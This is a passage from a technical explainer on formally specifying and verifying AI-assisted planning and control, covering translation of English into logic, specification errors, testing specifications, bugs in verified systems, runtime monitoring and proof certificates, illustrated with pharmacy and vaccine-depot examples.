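FRET, the NASA tool described earlier, translates structured English with fixed rules. Language models accept ordinary English and are now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). Some systems combine the two. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026), a language model produces an intermediate form, and a fixed procedure turns it into a formula with the same structure. The language model can't introduce errors in the last step, but its intermediate form can still misrepresent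 the original sentence.

Scores on the standard tests are close to perfect, but the tests have flaws too. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system in which several generators propose formulas, and software compares what the formulas mean and uses the differences to guide revisions. Its developers first removed 48% of the existing test data because the sentences were ambiguous or the reference formulas inconsistent. The system then scored 96% and 100% on the strictest versions of two test sets.

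Connecting a formula to a particular system is harder. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found that translators handled the logic of a sentence reliably but struggled to match its words to the variables of a new setting. Consider the sentence "After an outage begins, keep the operating theatres supplied until the generator starts". With U for "until", a translator can write:

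G (outage begins ⇒ (theatres supplied U generator started))

In the sentence, "started" could mean that the engine is running or that it is delivering power. If the engine runs for a minute before it delivers power, the theatres could be without power for that minute and the formula would still be true. The standard "until" also requires that the generator eventually start, which the speaker may not have intended.

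NeuroSTAR's developers met a similar problem when they turned to driving law. Their main limitation was that the available variables did not cover what the rules were about. The German rule on following distance poses the same difficulty because it does not define "far enough".

### Policy documents into logical rules

Automated Reasoning checks, a public service from Amazon Web Services, turns a company's written policy into logical rules and tests a chatbot's answers against them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described the method, and a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives fuller results.

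The service splits the document into passages. A language model writes variables and rules for each passage, and repairs any that have invalid syntax. Software then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. The service produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document, and the customer's experts can inspect, test and correct them.

To check an answer, the service has three language models separately translate it into premises and a conclusion. A solver tests whether the translations have the same meaning. By default, all three must agree. The service approves the answer only if its conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

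An and colleagues give the example of a park visitor over 65 who has $35.40 to spend on a low-season ticket. A chatbot replies that this is not enough. The low-season price is $37.50, which comes to $35.75 after a 40% discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. The park also sells credit at $0.60 per dollar. Using credit reduces the discount to 25% but lowers the total cost to $35.34, which the visitor can afford. Two language models rated the chatbot's answer correct, while the solver found the cheaper combination.

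The service's headline figure is 99.4% "soundness", the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. The researchers checked 563 questions and answers three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The service approved 179 answers and was wrong about ten of them. A service that approved nothing would have 100% soundness, so a customer who sees an approval may care more that 5.6% of approvals were wrong.

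The service also approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 15%. With a single translation instead of three, it approved 317 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. Repeated translation therefore prevented 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones, and the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. For Amazon, this caution may be worthwhile, because the chatbot revises a rejected answer or a person takes over. On policies from six businesses, whose rules people had already reviewed and refined, the approval rate rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision, as judged by the service itself.

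The soundness test, by contrast, used rules that no person had reviewed. Its figures measure how well answers were checked against those rules, but do not directly measure how faithfully the rules represent the policy. Repeated translation can't correct a mistake in the rules, because all three translations of an answer use the same rules. The researchers made the wrong answers by editing correct ones, for example by removing a condition, and real chatbots may make other mistakes.

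An and colleagues studied an automatic draft of the rules in one airline's refund policy. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and much later lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The draft contained both rules but did not make the second an exception to the first, so they contradicted each other for a passenger who was denied boarding. After people corrected the draft, wrong approvals fell from two in 18 to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45%. The test had only 62 cases, and people had used some of them while correcting the draft.

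### Errors that a syntax check misses

*SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes syntactic errors, which stop the program or leave the solver without a feasible answer, from semantic errors, where the program runs and solves the wrong problem. *OptArgus* (2026) lists many errors of the second kind, including missing constraints, reversed inequalities and variables that have no effect. The depot could encounter these five:

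| Error | What the manager means | What the draft contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted constraint | Packs for B travel in the van | No b ≤ 400n | The plan sends 150 packs to B without a trip, for £60 |
| Invented default | One trip may serve both hospitals | Separate trips only | The depot pays £150 instead of £110 |
| Wrong unit | B needs 150 boxes of four packs | b ≥ 150 packs | B can receive as little as a quarter of what it needs |
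| Reversed condition | If a pack got too warm, hold it back | If a pack is held back, it got too warm | Warm packs may go out |
| Trivially true statement | Hold packs that are below 2°C or above 8°C | Hold packs that are below 2°C and above 8°C | No pack can meet the condition, so nothing can break the rule |

All five drafts pass a syntax and type check. The check can confirm that b is a number and that "held back" is true or false, but it can't confirm that a draft matches what the manager meant. The reversed condition, for instance, uses the same two variables and the same arrow as the correct one. A language that attaches units to numbers would detect a comparison of boxes with packs, but only if the draft had labelled the 150 as boxes.

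Running the solver exposes some of these errors, because a plan that delivers packs without a trip looks odd to anyone who reads it. Others are harder to notice. The £150 plan looks reasonable, and the temperature rule causes no trouble because it never applies. To find errors like these, somebody has to compare the draft with what people want. One way, which Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, is to translate the formulas back into English and then into logic again.

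### Stating intent as the hard step

In March 2026 Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research argued that such errors are now the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software. A request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. An AI system will pick one reading and write plausible code for it. According to *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), programs that verify code are mature but have nothing to check until somebody states the intended result precisely. That statement can't be checked against a reference answer, because only the user knows what they meant.

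Some of Lahiri's evidence shows that precise statements are useful. In work from 2024, conditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. In a study of 15 professional developers, a tool called TiCoder found inputs for which candidate programs gave different outputs, and the developers picked the right one. Their success in judging AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. Another system, 3DGen, helped translate 20 network data formats from English documents into a specialised formal language, from which a compiler generated provably correct code.

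Other evidence shows how easily people approve a bad specification. GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements that appear in both lists. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because the specification didn't require the result to include every shared element.

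None of these studies directly compares the difficulty of stating intent with that of writing code or proofs. Most used small, self-contained problems, and one method caught only one bug in eight. OR-License gives a better comparison because it classifies the agents' errors. Implementation and delivery was the largest category for only two of the eleven models, and it accounted for just a third of the errors made by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those two. Its other errors arose earlier, when it interpreted the request, data, constraints or objective. This supports Lahiri's view for business planning, although programming errors still matter.

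Ammann's 2026 programme thesis argues that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people write and audit them.

### What people should still decide

A language model can name the variables, write the constraints in the solver's language, repair syntax and suggest alternative readings. The people responsible for the system should choose the objective and the acceptable risk, and say which limits are absolute and which the controller may break for a penalty. They must also supply facts that only they know, such as whether the van can visit two hospitals in one trip.

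Someone also has to decide what ambiguous wording means. Under the airline's policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it was unclear whether this included those who took the delayed flight. Disagreement between drafts can show where such decisions are needed. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that formalising the same medical-device requirements several times exposed hidden ambiguities. Agreement is weaker evidence that the wording is clear, because several language models can default to the same interpretation. If three models assume separate trips to the two hospitals, the manager will see no disagreement and still pay £40 too much.

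A manager can make these decisions easier to find by asking the AI to list, with each formula, the sentence it came from, its units, and any assumption that the sentence does not support. For the depot, the constraints on separate trips would then appear with no supporting sentence, and the manager could correct them before running the solver.

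## Checking the formal statement against intentions and the world

After a manager has corrected a draft line by line, it can still contain two kinds of error that no proof will reveal. The specification may differ from what people meant, and the model may differ from the real system. Only the people responsible can judge what they meant, while checking the model requires measurements, for example to show whether patients really need 20 packs a week.

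### Why reading the formula is not enough

The obvious way to check a specification is to ask people to read it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well this works by showing 62 people sets of temporal-logic rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid, and asking whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. The participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

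The participants tended to approve what they saw. When the rules allowed the robots to lose, most answers were wrong. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Showing the rules as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

### Cases for people to accept or reject

People can judge a particular case without reading a formula. For example, if the depot's draft leaves out the 900-pack stock limit, a plan to send 1,000 packs will satisfy the draft, but the manager would reject it at once.

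A good set of test cases includes inputs that the statement should allow, inputs that it should not, acceptable results and unacceptable ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used all four to test specifications that AI agents wrote for 581 programming-contest problems. Contestants had written some of the cases to break other people's programs. The best agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, while agents on other leading models did so for 51% to 58%. Newer models have since replaced these.

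Measured success fell as the researchers added more varied tests, so a team that tries only a few easy cases will overrate its specification. A language model that judged the specifications by reading them missed 26% of the failures that the tests found, so review by another AI system was no substitute for testing.

Experts have limited time, so software should choose the most informative cases for them to judge. The two readings of "running out" in the pharmacy example differ only when patients need exactly as many packs as the shelf holds. The manager can choose between them by answering one question: "You had 31 packs and patients used all 31. Was that a shortage?" *NeuroSTAR* finds such cases for temporal formulas by converting each formula into a machine that accepts or rejects sequences of events, then comparing the machines.

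*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes software that learns a formal specification by asking a user about example behaviours. The software keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits the user's answers so far, then shows the user a behaviour that one of these formulas allows and another forbids. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next, but one candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow each pickup. The software shows the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", and the user rejects it, which eliminates that candidate.

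When the software compared all rival formulas, it found the right one for all 36 targets, from as many as 5.1 million candidates. On average it needed fewer than seven answers beyond an initial ten. However, a program stood in for the user and labelled every behaviour correctly. Each answer eliminates all the formulas that contradict it, so a planner who mislabelled one behaviour would eliminate the right formula.

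Examples also have a theoretical limit, which *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) examines. No finite set of finite examples can separate "the order eventually arrives" from every rule of the form "the order arrives within n days". If the slowest delivery the user accepted took 30 days, "within 30 days" fits the examples equally well. A team should therefore ask about deadlines directly.

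### Deliberate errors

Another test is to damage a correct solution and see whether the specification rejects the result. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates this for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the program with one that always answers zero, and the verifier accepted it. For a ladder whose only rung is 463 units up, with steps of at most one unit, the original program answers 462. The altered program and this input together certify that the specification is weak, and anyone can check this by running both programs on the input.

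Of the 3,910 specifications the researchers examined, 3,323 (85%) allowed more than one answer to some input. Existing labels had hidden much of this weakness. In one part of a public collection, 70% of the specifications labelled "strong" were weak. In a collection labelled by hand, 20 of 218 labels were wrong, and 19 of those were on weak specifications labelled "strong". Amaral had earlier applied the technique to 794 real-world programs in *MutDafny* (2025). Amaral inspected a subset of the alterations that escaped detection and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

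A weak specification is sometimes adequate. For example, either of two equally cheap plans may suit the depot. Even a specification that allows exactly one answer may require the wrong one. Whenever an altered program meets the specification, somebody has to decide whether its behaviour is acceptable.

Teams can use this test before anyone has written a program. Lahiri describes taking a case with a known correct result, changing the result, and checking that the specification rejects it. If the pharmacy changes its stock from 31 to 30, its specification should reject the result. It should still accept a stock of 60, because only the objective penalises excess stock.

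Silva and colleagues also ask the verifier to prove a false statement. If the verifier succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from them. For example, if a pharmacy model required weekly demand to be both above 20 and below 15, the verifier could prove that an empty shelf never causes a shortage.

### A second formalisation

If two people or programs formalise the same sentence independently, a solver can look for a case on which their formulas differ. Bayless and colleagues explain that when the translations in Amazon's policy checker disagree, the checker shows the user two of them and a situation that fits only one. But language models can share a misunderstanding, in which case their formulas agree and the comparison does not reveal the error.

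*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) therefore derives the second version from a hand-built grammar of English. The grammar can produce several readings of one sentence. For example, "Every ward has a backup fridge" could mean that each ward has its own fridge or that all the wards share one. The software accepts a language model's formula if it is equivalent to any of the readings. It rejects the formula only after checking every reading, and gives no verdict if it cannot complete the search.

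When Clark and Katz used the software to filter formulas for reasoning problems, every answer that passed was correct. The software also helped language models repair rejected formulas, raising the repair rate from 4.8% to 22.8% with feedback and to 62.6% when it showed them the grammar's closest reading. Its logic has no arithmetic, so it could not check the pharmacy's formula. It also cannot determine which reading the speaker meant, so the wards might still end up sharing one fridge when each expected its own.

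Amrollahi and colleagues tested their round trip from logic to English and back on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They used a solver to check whether the final formula was equivalent to the original. At first, 45% to 66% of the rules passed. The researchers then had a language model identify the faulty step and repaired it, which raised the share to between 78% and 95%.

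Passing this test is only moderate evidence that a formula is right. A separate program compared the original English with the new English and flagged about 16% of the rules that passed, against 28% of those that failed. The program makes mistakes, but translation errors can also pass the test. If the first translation drops an exception, the new English lacks it too, so the second formula matches the first.

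A person can catch the missing exception by comparing the new English with the original. Amazon's service produces its English from fixed templates, which prevents a language model from obscuring an error. But participants in Siu and colleagues' study struggled to work out the consequences of rules even in English, so readers also need concrete cases.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Errors of these kinds occur in real verified software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Each had a computer-checked proof. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes. They read the code and documentation to identify assumptions, and checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others. They also ran the systems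 while a test program duplicated and reordered messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false error reports.

They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a client program tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | A server assumed that every request arrives in one piece |

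The other specification bug was an omission. One system carried out a repeated request only once, but its specification did not require this. The researchers removed the protection by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. The system's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they thought the property they had set out to prove did not include this protection. A proof could not settle this disagreement, because it was about what the specification was meant to guarantee.

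More alarmingly, an installation package contained incompatible libraries that crashed the prover, and the build tool then approved every program it received, including ones that asserted a falsehood.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Those systems were larger and had many more users, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the pattern suggests that the proofs worked. An error in verified code can survive only if a matching error in the specification or verifier hides it, but a single mistake in the surrounding code can crash a server. Nine of the 11 bugs in that code made servers crash or hang.

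Three research prototypes are a small sample, but other studies found similar problems. Fonseca and colleagues cite tests of 11 compilers that exposed more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in a verified compiler. Silva and colleagues cite a later tool that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. A proof greatly reduces errors in the part it covers, so testers should concentrate on the specification, the tools and the connections to the rest of the system. In the 2017 study these came to only a few hundred lines per component, and the team's test kit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

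A stock controller depends on similar connections. If a barcode scanner counts a box of four packs as one pack, the controller will order too much even if its proof is correct. The 11 bugs in the connecting code were also false assumptions about the world outside the proof. A team can look for such assumptions in its model in much the same way.

### Testing the model on new data

A model usually fits the records it was built from better than it fits new ones, so a team should hold some records back for testing. Suppose the pharmacy has two years of records, during which mean demand rose steadily from 15 packs a week to 25. If an analyst fits the model to a random half of the weeks and tests it on the other half, both halves average about 20 and the model looks right. If the analyst fits it to the first year and tests it on the second, the model predicts a mean of 17.5 but the actual mean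 is 22.5, a gap far too large for chance. The held-back records should therefore come from a later period than the rest, because the model will be used on later weeks too. The team should also test on them only once, because revising the model until it passes would fit it to those records as well.

The test has to cover whatever the guarantee depends on. If clustered illness doubles the variance of demand but leaves the mean at 20, the variance in a year of weekly records would differ from the assumed value by about five standard errors. An analyst who compared only the averages would miss this difference.

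Ordinary records seldom include the worst conditions, so engineers have to create them. The hospital's guarantee that vaccines stay cold for 44 minutes assumes a room no warmer than 25°C. To test it, engineers can heat the room to 25°C, fill the fridge with dummy vials, and cut the power just before the compressor would have started. If the vials reach 8°C after 35 minutes, the model is wrong, even if its average error over the past year was tiny. Engineers should also combine stresses that have a common cause, since one storm can cut the power and delay the generator.

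If the team relies on a simulator, the team can feed it the recorded room temperatures and power cuts, and compare the simulated fridge's behaviour with the real fridge's log minute by minute. The team can then run a new controller alongside the staff for a few months, without letting it act, and record what it would have done. This tests the controller's predictions, but not how people respond to its actions. If the depot starts to ration vaccines in proportion to orders, for example, hospitals may order more than they need, which would not appear in any earlier record. Only a limited field trial can reveal such reactions, and the team should agree in advance when it would stop the trial.

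### How an optimiser finds a model's errors

Even a model that is accurate almost everywhere can mislead a program that searches for the best plan. Suppose a route planner for vans carrying vaccines has travel times for 1,000 sections of road, all correct except one, which was entered as one minute instead of 20. The average error is only about one second per section, and a driver who chose roads at random would rarely use the faulty one. But the planner looks for fast routes, so it will send vans along that section whenever the false figure makes the route look fastest, and the vaccines will spend 19 minutes longer on the road than planned.

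Random errors cause a similar problem. Suppose 100 delivery plans would each really cost £1,000, and the model's estimates are correct on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of £50. The plan that looks cheapest will have an estimated cost of about £875, because the search picks the plan whose cost the model underestimated most. With 10,000 plans, the lowest estimate would be about £807, while the real cost would still be £1,000. A more powerful search therefore widens the gap between estimated and real cost. If the model estimated risk instead of cost, the search would favour plans whose risk the model had underestimated.

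The team should therefore test the model on the plans that the optimiser chooses. It can re-estimate the chosen plan's cost from separate data, which in this example would give about £1,000 on average. It can drive the proposed route before sending vaccines along it, then correct the model and rerun the optimiser, repeating these steps until the chosen plans perform as predicted. It can also search for inputs on which the predictions of a simple model and a more detailed one differ most.

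Ranges also help, if they are wide where data are scarce. If nobody has timed a section of road, the model can allow anything from one minute to 30, and a planner that assumes the worst case won't favour that section. But if the modeller had given the false one-minute entry a range of one to two minutes, the planner would still send vans that way.

### Runtime monitors and fallback

Conditions also change after testing, so a runtime monitor has to keep comparing the model with reality. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis treats such monitoring as an additional layer of defence.

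Suppose the pharmacy's patients need 200 packs over eight weeks, an average of 25 a week. The model predicts a mean of 20 a week, or 160 in total. If the model were right, the chance of patients needing 200 or more would be about 0.13%. The pharmacy should therefore suspend its guarantee of a weekly risk below 1%, raise its stock, and find out what has changed. It can keep dispensing the drug in the meantime.

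Thirty-seven packs are enough if the new mean is exactly 25. But at 95% confidence, eight weeks of records are also compatible with a mean as high as 28, which would require 41 packs. The pharmacy could hold 41 until it has enough records to narrow the range.

The eight-week test is slow. If the mean jumps to 25, the total has about an even chance of reaching 200 in the next eight weeks. By then, there is a 57% chance that the pharmacy has already run out at least once. A more sensitive test could warn when demand reaches 95 packs in four weeks. This would detect the jump within four weeks about 70% of the time, but would give a false warning in about one four-week period in 18. Since six extra packs cost little, the pharmacy could respond to a warning by raising its stock to 37, and suspend the guarantee only on stronger evidence.

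False alarms add up when a pharmacy monitors many drugs. With 300 drugs in similar demand, even the strict test would produce two or three false alarms a year. If staff learn to ignore alarms, the monitor is useless, so the thresholds should account for the number of tests.

The monitor also has to leave time for the fallback. If the room warms past 25°C during a power cut, the fridge may stay cold for only 32 minutes, while the generator can take 40. An alarm at 25°C could come too late for staff to move the vaccines, so an alarm at 23°C would give them more time, provided they have another cold place to use. The monitor should also raise an alarm if the thermometer stops sending readings.

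The fallback itself needs testing, because it runs only when something has already gone wrong. Three of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in code meant to let a server recover after a crash. If the fallback is for staff to order by hand, they need regular practice, or they may have forgotten how by the time the controller fails.

### Change control

Not every change invalidates a guarantee. The team has to ask whether the change takes the real system outside the model, or alters the claim that somebody proved. In the pharmacy, the answers would be:

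| Change | New model? | New proof? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean demand rises from 20 to 22, and the model allows 15 to 25 | No | No | The proof already covers the whole range |
| Mean demand rises to 28, and the model allows 15 to 25 | Yes | Yes | Demand is outside the range |
| The manager cuts the permitted weekly risk to 0.1% | No | Yes | With a mean of 20, the pharmacy needs 35 packs instead of 31 |
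| The manager raises the permitted weekly risk to 2% | No | For performance only | 31 packs are still safe, but 30 would now be enough |
| The price of the drug doubles | No | No | The objective counts packs, not pounds |
| A different program searches for the stock level | No | No | The verifier checks the number, whichever program found it |
| New software places the orders | No | Yes | Somebody must show that it orders up to the right level |
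| Deliveries move from Monday to Tuesday | For the first week | For the first week | An eight-day gap raises that week's risk to about 4% |

The last change looks harmless because there is still one delivery a week. To catch changes like this, whoever proposes a change should check it against the written list of assumptions instead of judging by how large it seems. Software can also rerun all the cases that experts labelled earlier whenever somebody edits the specification.

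A proof about an outdated model looks as convincing as a proof about the current one. Ammann points out that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the actual system. Each certificate should therefore identify the exact versions of the model, specification and controller that it covers. A simple program can compare these with the versions in use and keep the controller from starting if they don't match.

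## Obtaining a solution and a certificate

A team with a well-tested formal statement still needs a plan or controller that satisfies the statement, and evidence that it does. AI systems can search for both. There are four main kinds of evidence: bounds from optimisation, exact checks of every state, certificates for random motion, and statistics from simulation.

### Why searching and checking are separate

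Finding a solution is usually much harder than checking one. In a 2026 programme thesis, Ammann therefore proposes leaving the search to AI and keeping the checker small and trusted. A faulty search can then waste time but cannot get a false claim past the checker, although it can still exploit errors in the model.

In *RPX*, Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this division to AI agents that rewrite optimisation programs to make them easier to solve. A wrong rewrite can look successful, because leaving out a constraint also makes a program easier to solve. Their checker therefore requires a certificate proving that every permitted solution of either program converts into a permitted solution of the other with at least as good an objective value. Both programs then have the same optimal value.

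In one of their examples, goods must pass through two links in a row, which cost 1 and 2 to open. The original program has a separate decision for each link, while the agent's version has a single decision to open both at a cost of 3. This rules out opening only one link, but doing that would cost money without getting any goods through.

An agent rewrote all 240 problems in a standard benchmark, the largest of which had 1.4 million variables. The checker certified every rewrite, in a median of 0.3 seconds, and rejected all 12,544 certificates known to be invalid. The researchers prepared the certificates after selecting the rewrites, so the 100% success rate does not mean that every rewrite an agent produces can be certified.

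### How far a plan is from the best possible

Suppose a solver finds a delivery schedule that costs £102,000 and proves that no schedule can cost less than £100,000. The schedule then costs at most 2% more than the best possible one, even if the best one is never found. Anyone can confirm the £102,000 by adding up the schedule's costs, but confirming the £100,000 minimum requires a certificate.

A smaller problem shows where such lower bounds come from. A depot must send out 350 packs. A large van carries 200 packs for £100, and a small van carries 100 for £60. If x and y are the numbers of large and small vans, the program is:

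minimise 100x + 60y, subject to 200x + 100y ≥ 350

Two large vans would cost £200. We can find a lower bound on cost by multiplying the constraint by 0.5, which gives 100x + 50y ≥ 175. A plan's cost, 100x + 60y, is at least as large as the left-hand side, so no plan costs less than £175. The £200 plan therefore costs at most 14.3% more than the cheapest plan.

The bound improves because vans come in whole numbers. Dividing the constraint by 100 gives 2x + y ≥ 3.5, and 2x + y is a whole number, so it must be at least 4. Multiplying 2x + y ≥ 4 by 50 gives 100x + 50y ≥ 200, so no plan costs less than £200 and two large vans are optimal. The certificate consists of the multipliers and the rounding step.

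Larger problems also need to be split into cases, such as "at most three large vans" and "at least four", with a bound for each. The free solver SCIP can record these steps in a file for a separate program to check, as Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) explain in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*. Almost all solvers round their numbers and tolerate tiny violations of the constraints, so accumulated errors can make a claimed bound false. SCIP's new exact mode avoids these errors but is about ten times slower. It solved 161 test cases within two hours each, compared with 342 in the default mode. SCIP also simplifies a problem before solving it, and the certificate proves the lower bound only for the simplified version.

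Certificates can be very large. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) describes a proof of one case of a mathematical conjecture. The researchers split the problem into 38 parts, whose certificates filled 14 gigabytes and took 33 minutes of computing time to check. According to an earlier estimate, a certificate for the undivided problem would have exceeded a terabyte, too much for the checker. The split had no certificate that a computer could check.

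Industry often accepts a small gap instead of waiting for the best plan. MISO, which runs the electricity grid in much of the central United States, stops its day-ahead scheduling after 20 minutes and accepts a gap below 1%, according to *A Configuration Based Pumped Storage Hydro Model in MISO Day-Ahead Market* (2020). In a test with 1,085 generators, three versions of the model reached gaps of 0.11% to 0.28%. If a schedule costs $10 million and has a gap of 0.28%, the best schedule would save at most about $28,000.

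All such bounds depend on the costs and limits in the model. If overtime costs more than the model assumes, the real gap may be larger than 2%.

### Checking every state

For a system with random events, a model checker can calculate the chance of failure from every state that the system can reach. Suppose a hospital runs on its generator during a power cut, and the following can happen each hour:

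| Generator now | Power cut ends | Runs normally | Overheated | Hospital loses power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running normally | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| Overheated | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |

To certify a bound on the chance of losing power, the model checker gives each state a number. Here it gives 0.004 to "running normally", 0.102 to "overheated", 0 to the end of the power cut and 1 to the loss of power. The verifier confirms that neither generator state has a number below the average of the numbers that may follow it:

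running normally: 0.48 × 0.004 + 0.02 × 0.102 = 0.00396 ≤ 0.004

overheated: 0.40 × 0.004 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.1016 ≤ 0.102

Since the average never rises from one hour to the next, the chance of ending at 1 cannot exceed the starting number. A generator that starts normally therefore has at most a 0.4% chance of failing the hospital during the power cut. The exact figure is 0.39%, but the verifier does not need to calculate it. If a controller can choose between actions, the inequality must hold for every action it might take.

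*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) adds certificates of this kind to the model checker Storm, because model checkers are complex programs with bugs and rounding errors. It also presents a separate certificate checker that is proved correct. Storm produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but ran out of time on most models with more than 10 million. The proof does not cover the program that turns a readable description of the system into a list of states.

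Ten million states are enough for only four drugs with 32 possible stock levels each. Four drugs give about one million combinations, and five give about 34 million. Continuous quantities such as temperature have infinitely many values, so engineers must first divide them into ranges. If this introduces an error of up to 0.2°C, they can guarantee that the fridge in the original model stays below 8°C by proving that the simplified one stays below 7.8°C. Abate (2025) notes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that such finite approximations are demanding to build and tend to grow too large.

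A *proof assistant*, a program that checks a mathematical proof step by step, can cover every state without listing them. Suppose the pharmacy wants to prove that its stock never exceeds the shelf's capacity C. The stock starts at or below C, dispensing only reduces it, and each order is at most C minus the current stock. The stock therefore stays at or below C after any number of weeks, whatever the value of C. A person or an AI system has to find the proof, however, and no procedure finds one for every true claim. Ammann expects AI agents to write proofs several orders of magnitude larger than today's, and ARIA is funding software to store and check them.

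### Certificates for random motion

The numbers for the generator's states can also come from a formula, which can cover infinitely many states. A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected value never rises. To bound the chance that a system becomes unsafe, the team needs a function V of its state that meets four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every permitted starting state.
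- V is at least β in every unsafe state.
- From any other state, the expected next value of V is no higher than its present value.

The chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most 1/β. To see why, let p be that chance and stop the process if the system becomes unsafe. V is at least β if this happens and never negative otherwise, so its average is at least p·β. That average also cannot exceed V's starting value, which is at most 1, so p·β ≤ 1.

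Consider a water tank whose level rises one step with probability 1/4 and falls one step with probability 3/4. Let k be the level and N the top, and suppose that the tank overflows when k reaches N. Take V = 3^(k−N). Its expected next value is:

¼ · 3^(k+1−N) + ¾ · 3^(k−1−N) = (¾ + ¼) · 3^(k−N) = V

If the system starts six steps below the top, V starts at 3⁻⁶ = 1/729 and equals 1 at the top. Dividing V by its starting value puts it in the form above, with β = 729, so the probability of overflow is at most 1/729, or about 0.14%.

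This bound applies only until the tank first empties, because an empty tank's level cannot fall and the last condition then fails. For a tank ten steps deep, the exact probability of overflowing before emptying is 1 in 738, so the bound is close. But if the operator refills the tank to six steps below the top every day and lets it drain, the chance of an overflow within a year could be as high as 39%. Refilling a deeper tank to twelve steps below the top would reduce this to about 0.07%.

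The bound also depends on the probability of 1/4. If the level could rise with a probability as high as 0.3, the verifier would reject V, because V's expected value could grow by 13% per step. The function (7/3)^(k−N) passes the verifier's check for every probability up to 0.3 and gives a bound of 1 in 161.

Some specifications also require the system to reach a goal, such as an empty tank. For these, *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition, which requires the expected value of V to fall until the system reaches the goal. For the tank, replacing 3 with 2.9 makes the expected value fall by 1.6% per step. The probability that the tank empties without overflowing is then at least 594/595.

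### Learned certificates

A suitable V for an aircraft or a robot is rarely as simple as a power of three. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) trained neural networks to serve as V and tested the method on three control tasks. In such methods, a network learns from sampled states, then a verifier checks the conditions on all states and returns any states that violate them for further training.

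Kong and colleagues build the check into the training. Their program divides the possible states into cells and calculates limits on the network's values within each cell. It stops training once these limits prove that the conditions hold in every cell. To guarantee success with a probability of 95%, β must be 20. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions, which are the separate quantities needed to describe the state. The researchers measured this on a family of standard random-growth models:

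| Dimensions | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The largest system for which they proved that the conditions hold everywhere had five dimensions. A 2025 method by Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory at three dimensions. Kong and colleagues trained the controller together with its certificate, and their largest systems had three dimensions. One of these modelled a tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight, and the computation took 23 hours.

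For ten dimensions, they replaced the cells with a million sampled states and finished in about 90 seconds. With 99.9999999% confidence, the conditions fail on at most 0.013% of the states, weighted by how likely the sampling is to choose them. However, the system may drift into states where the conditions fail, and the bound on its safety then no longer follows.

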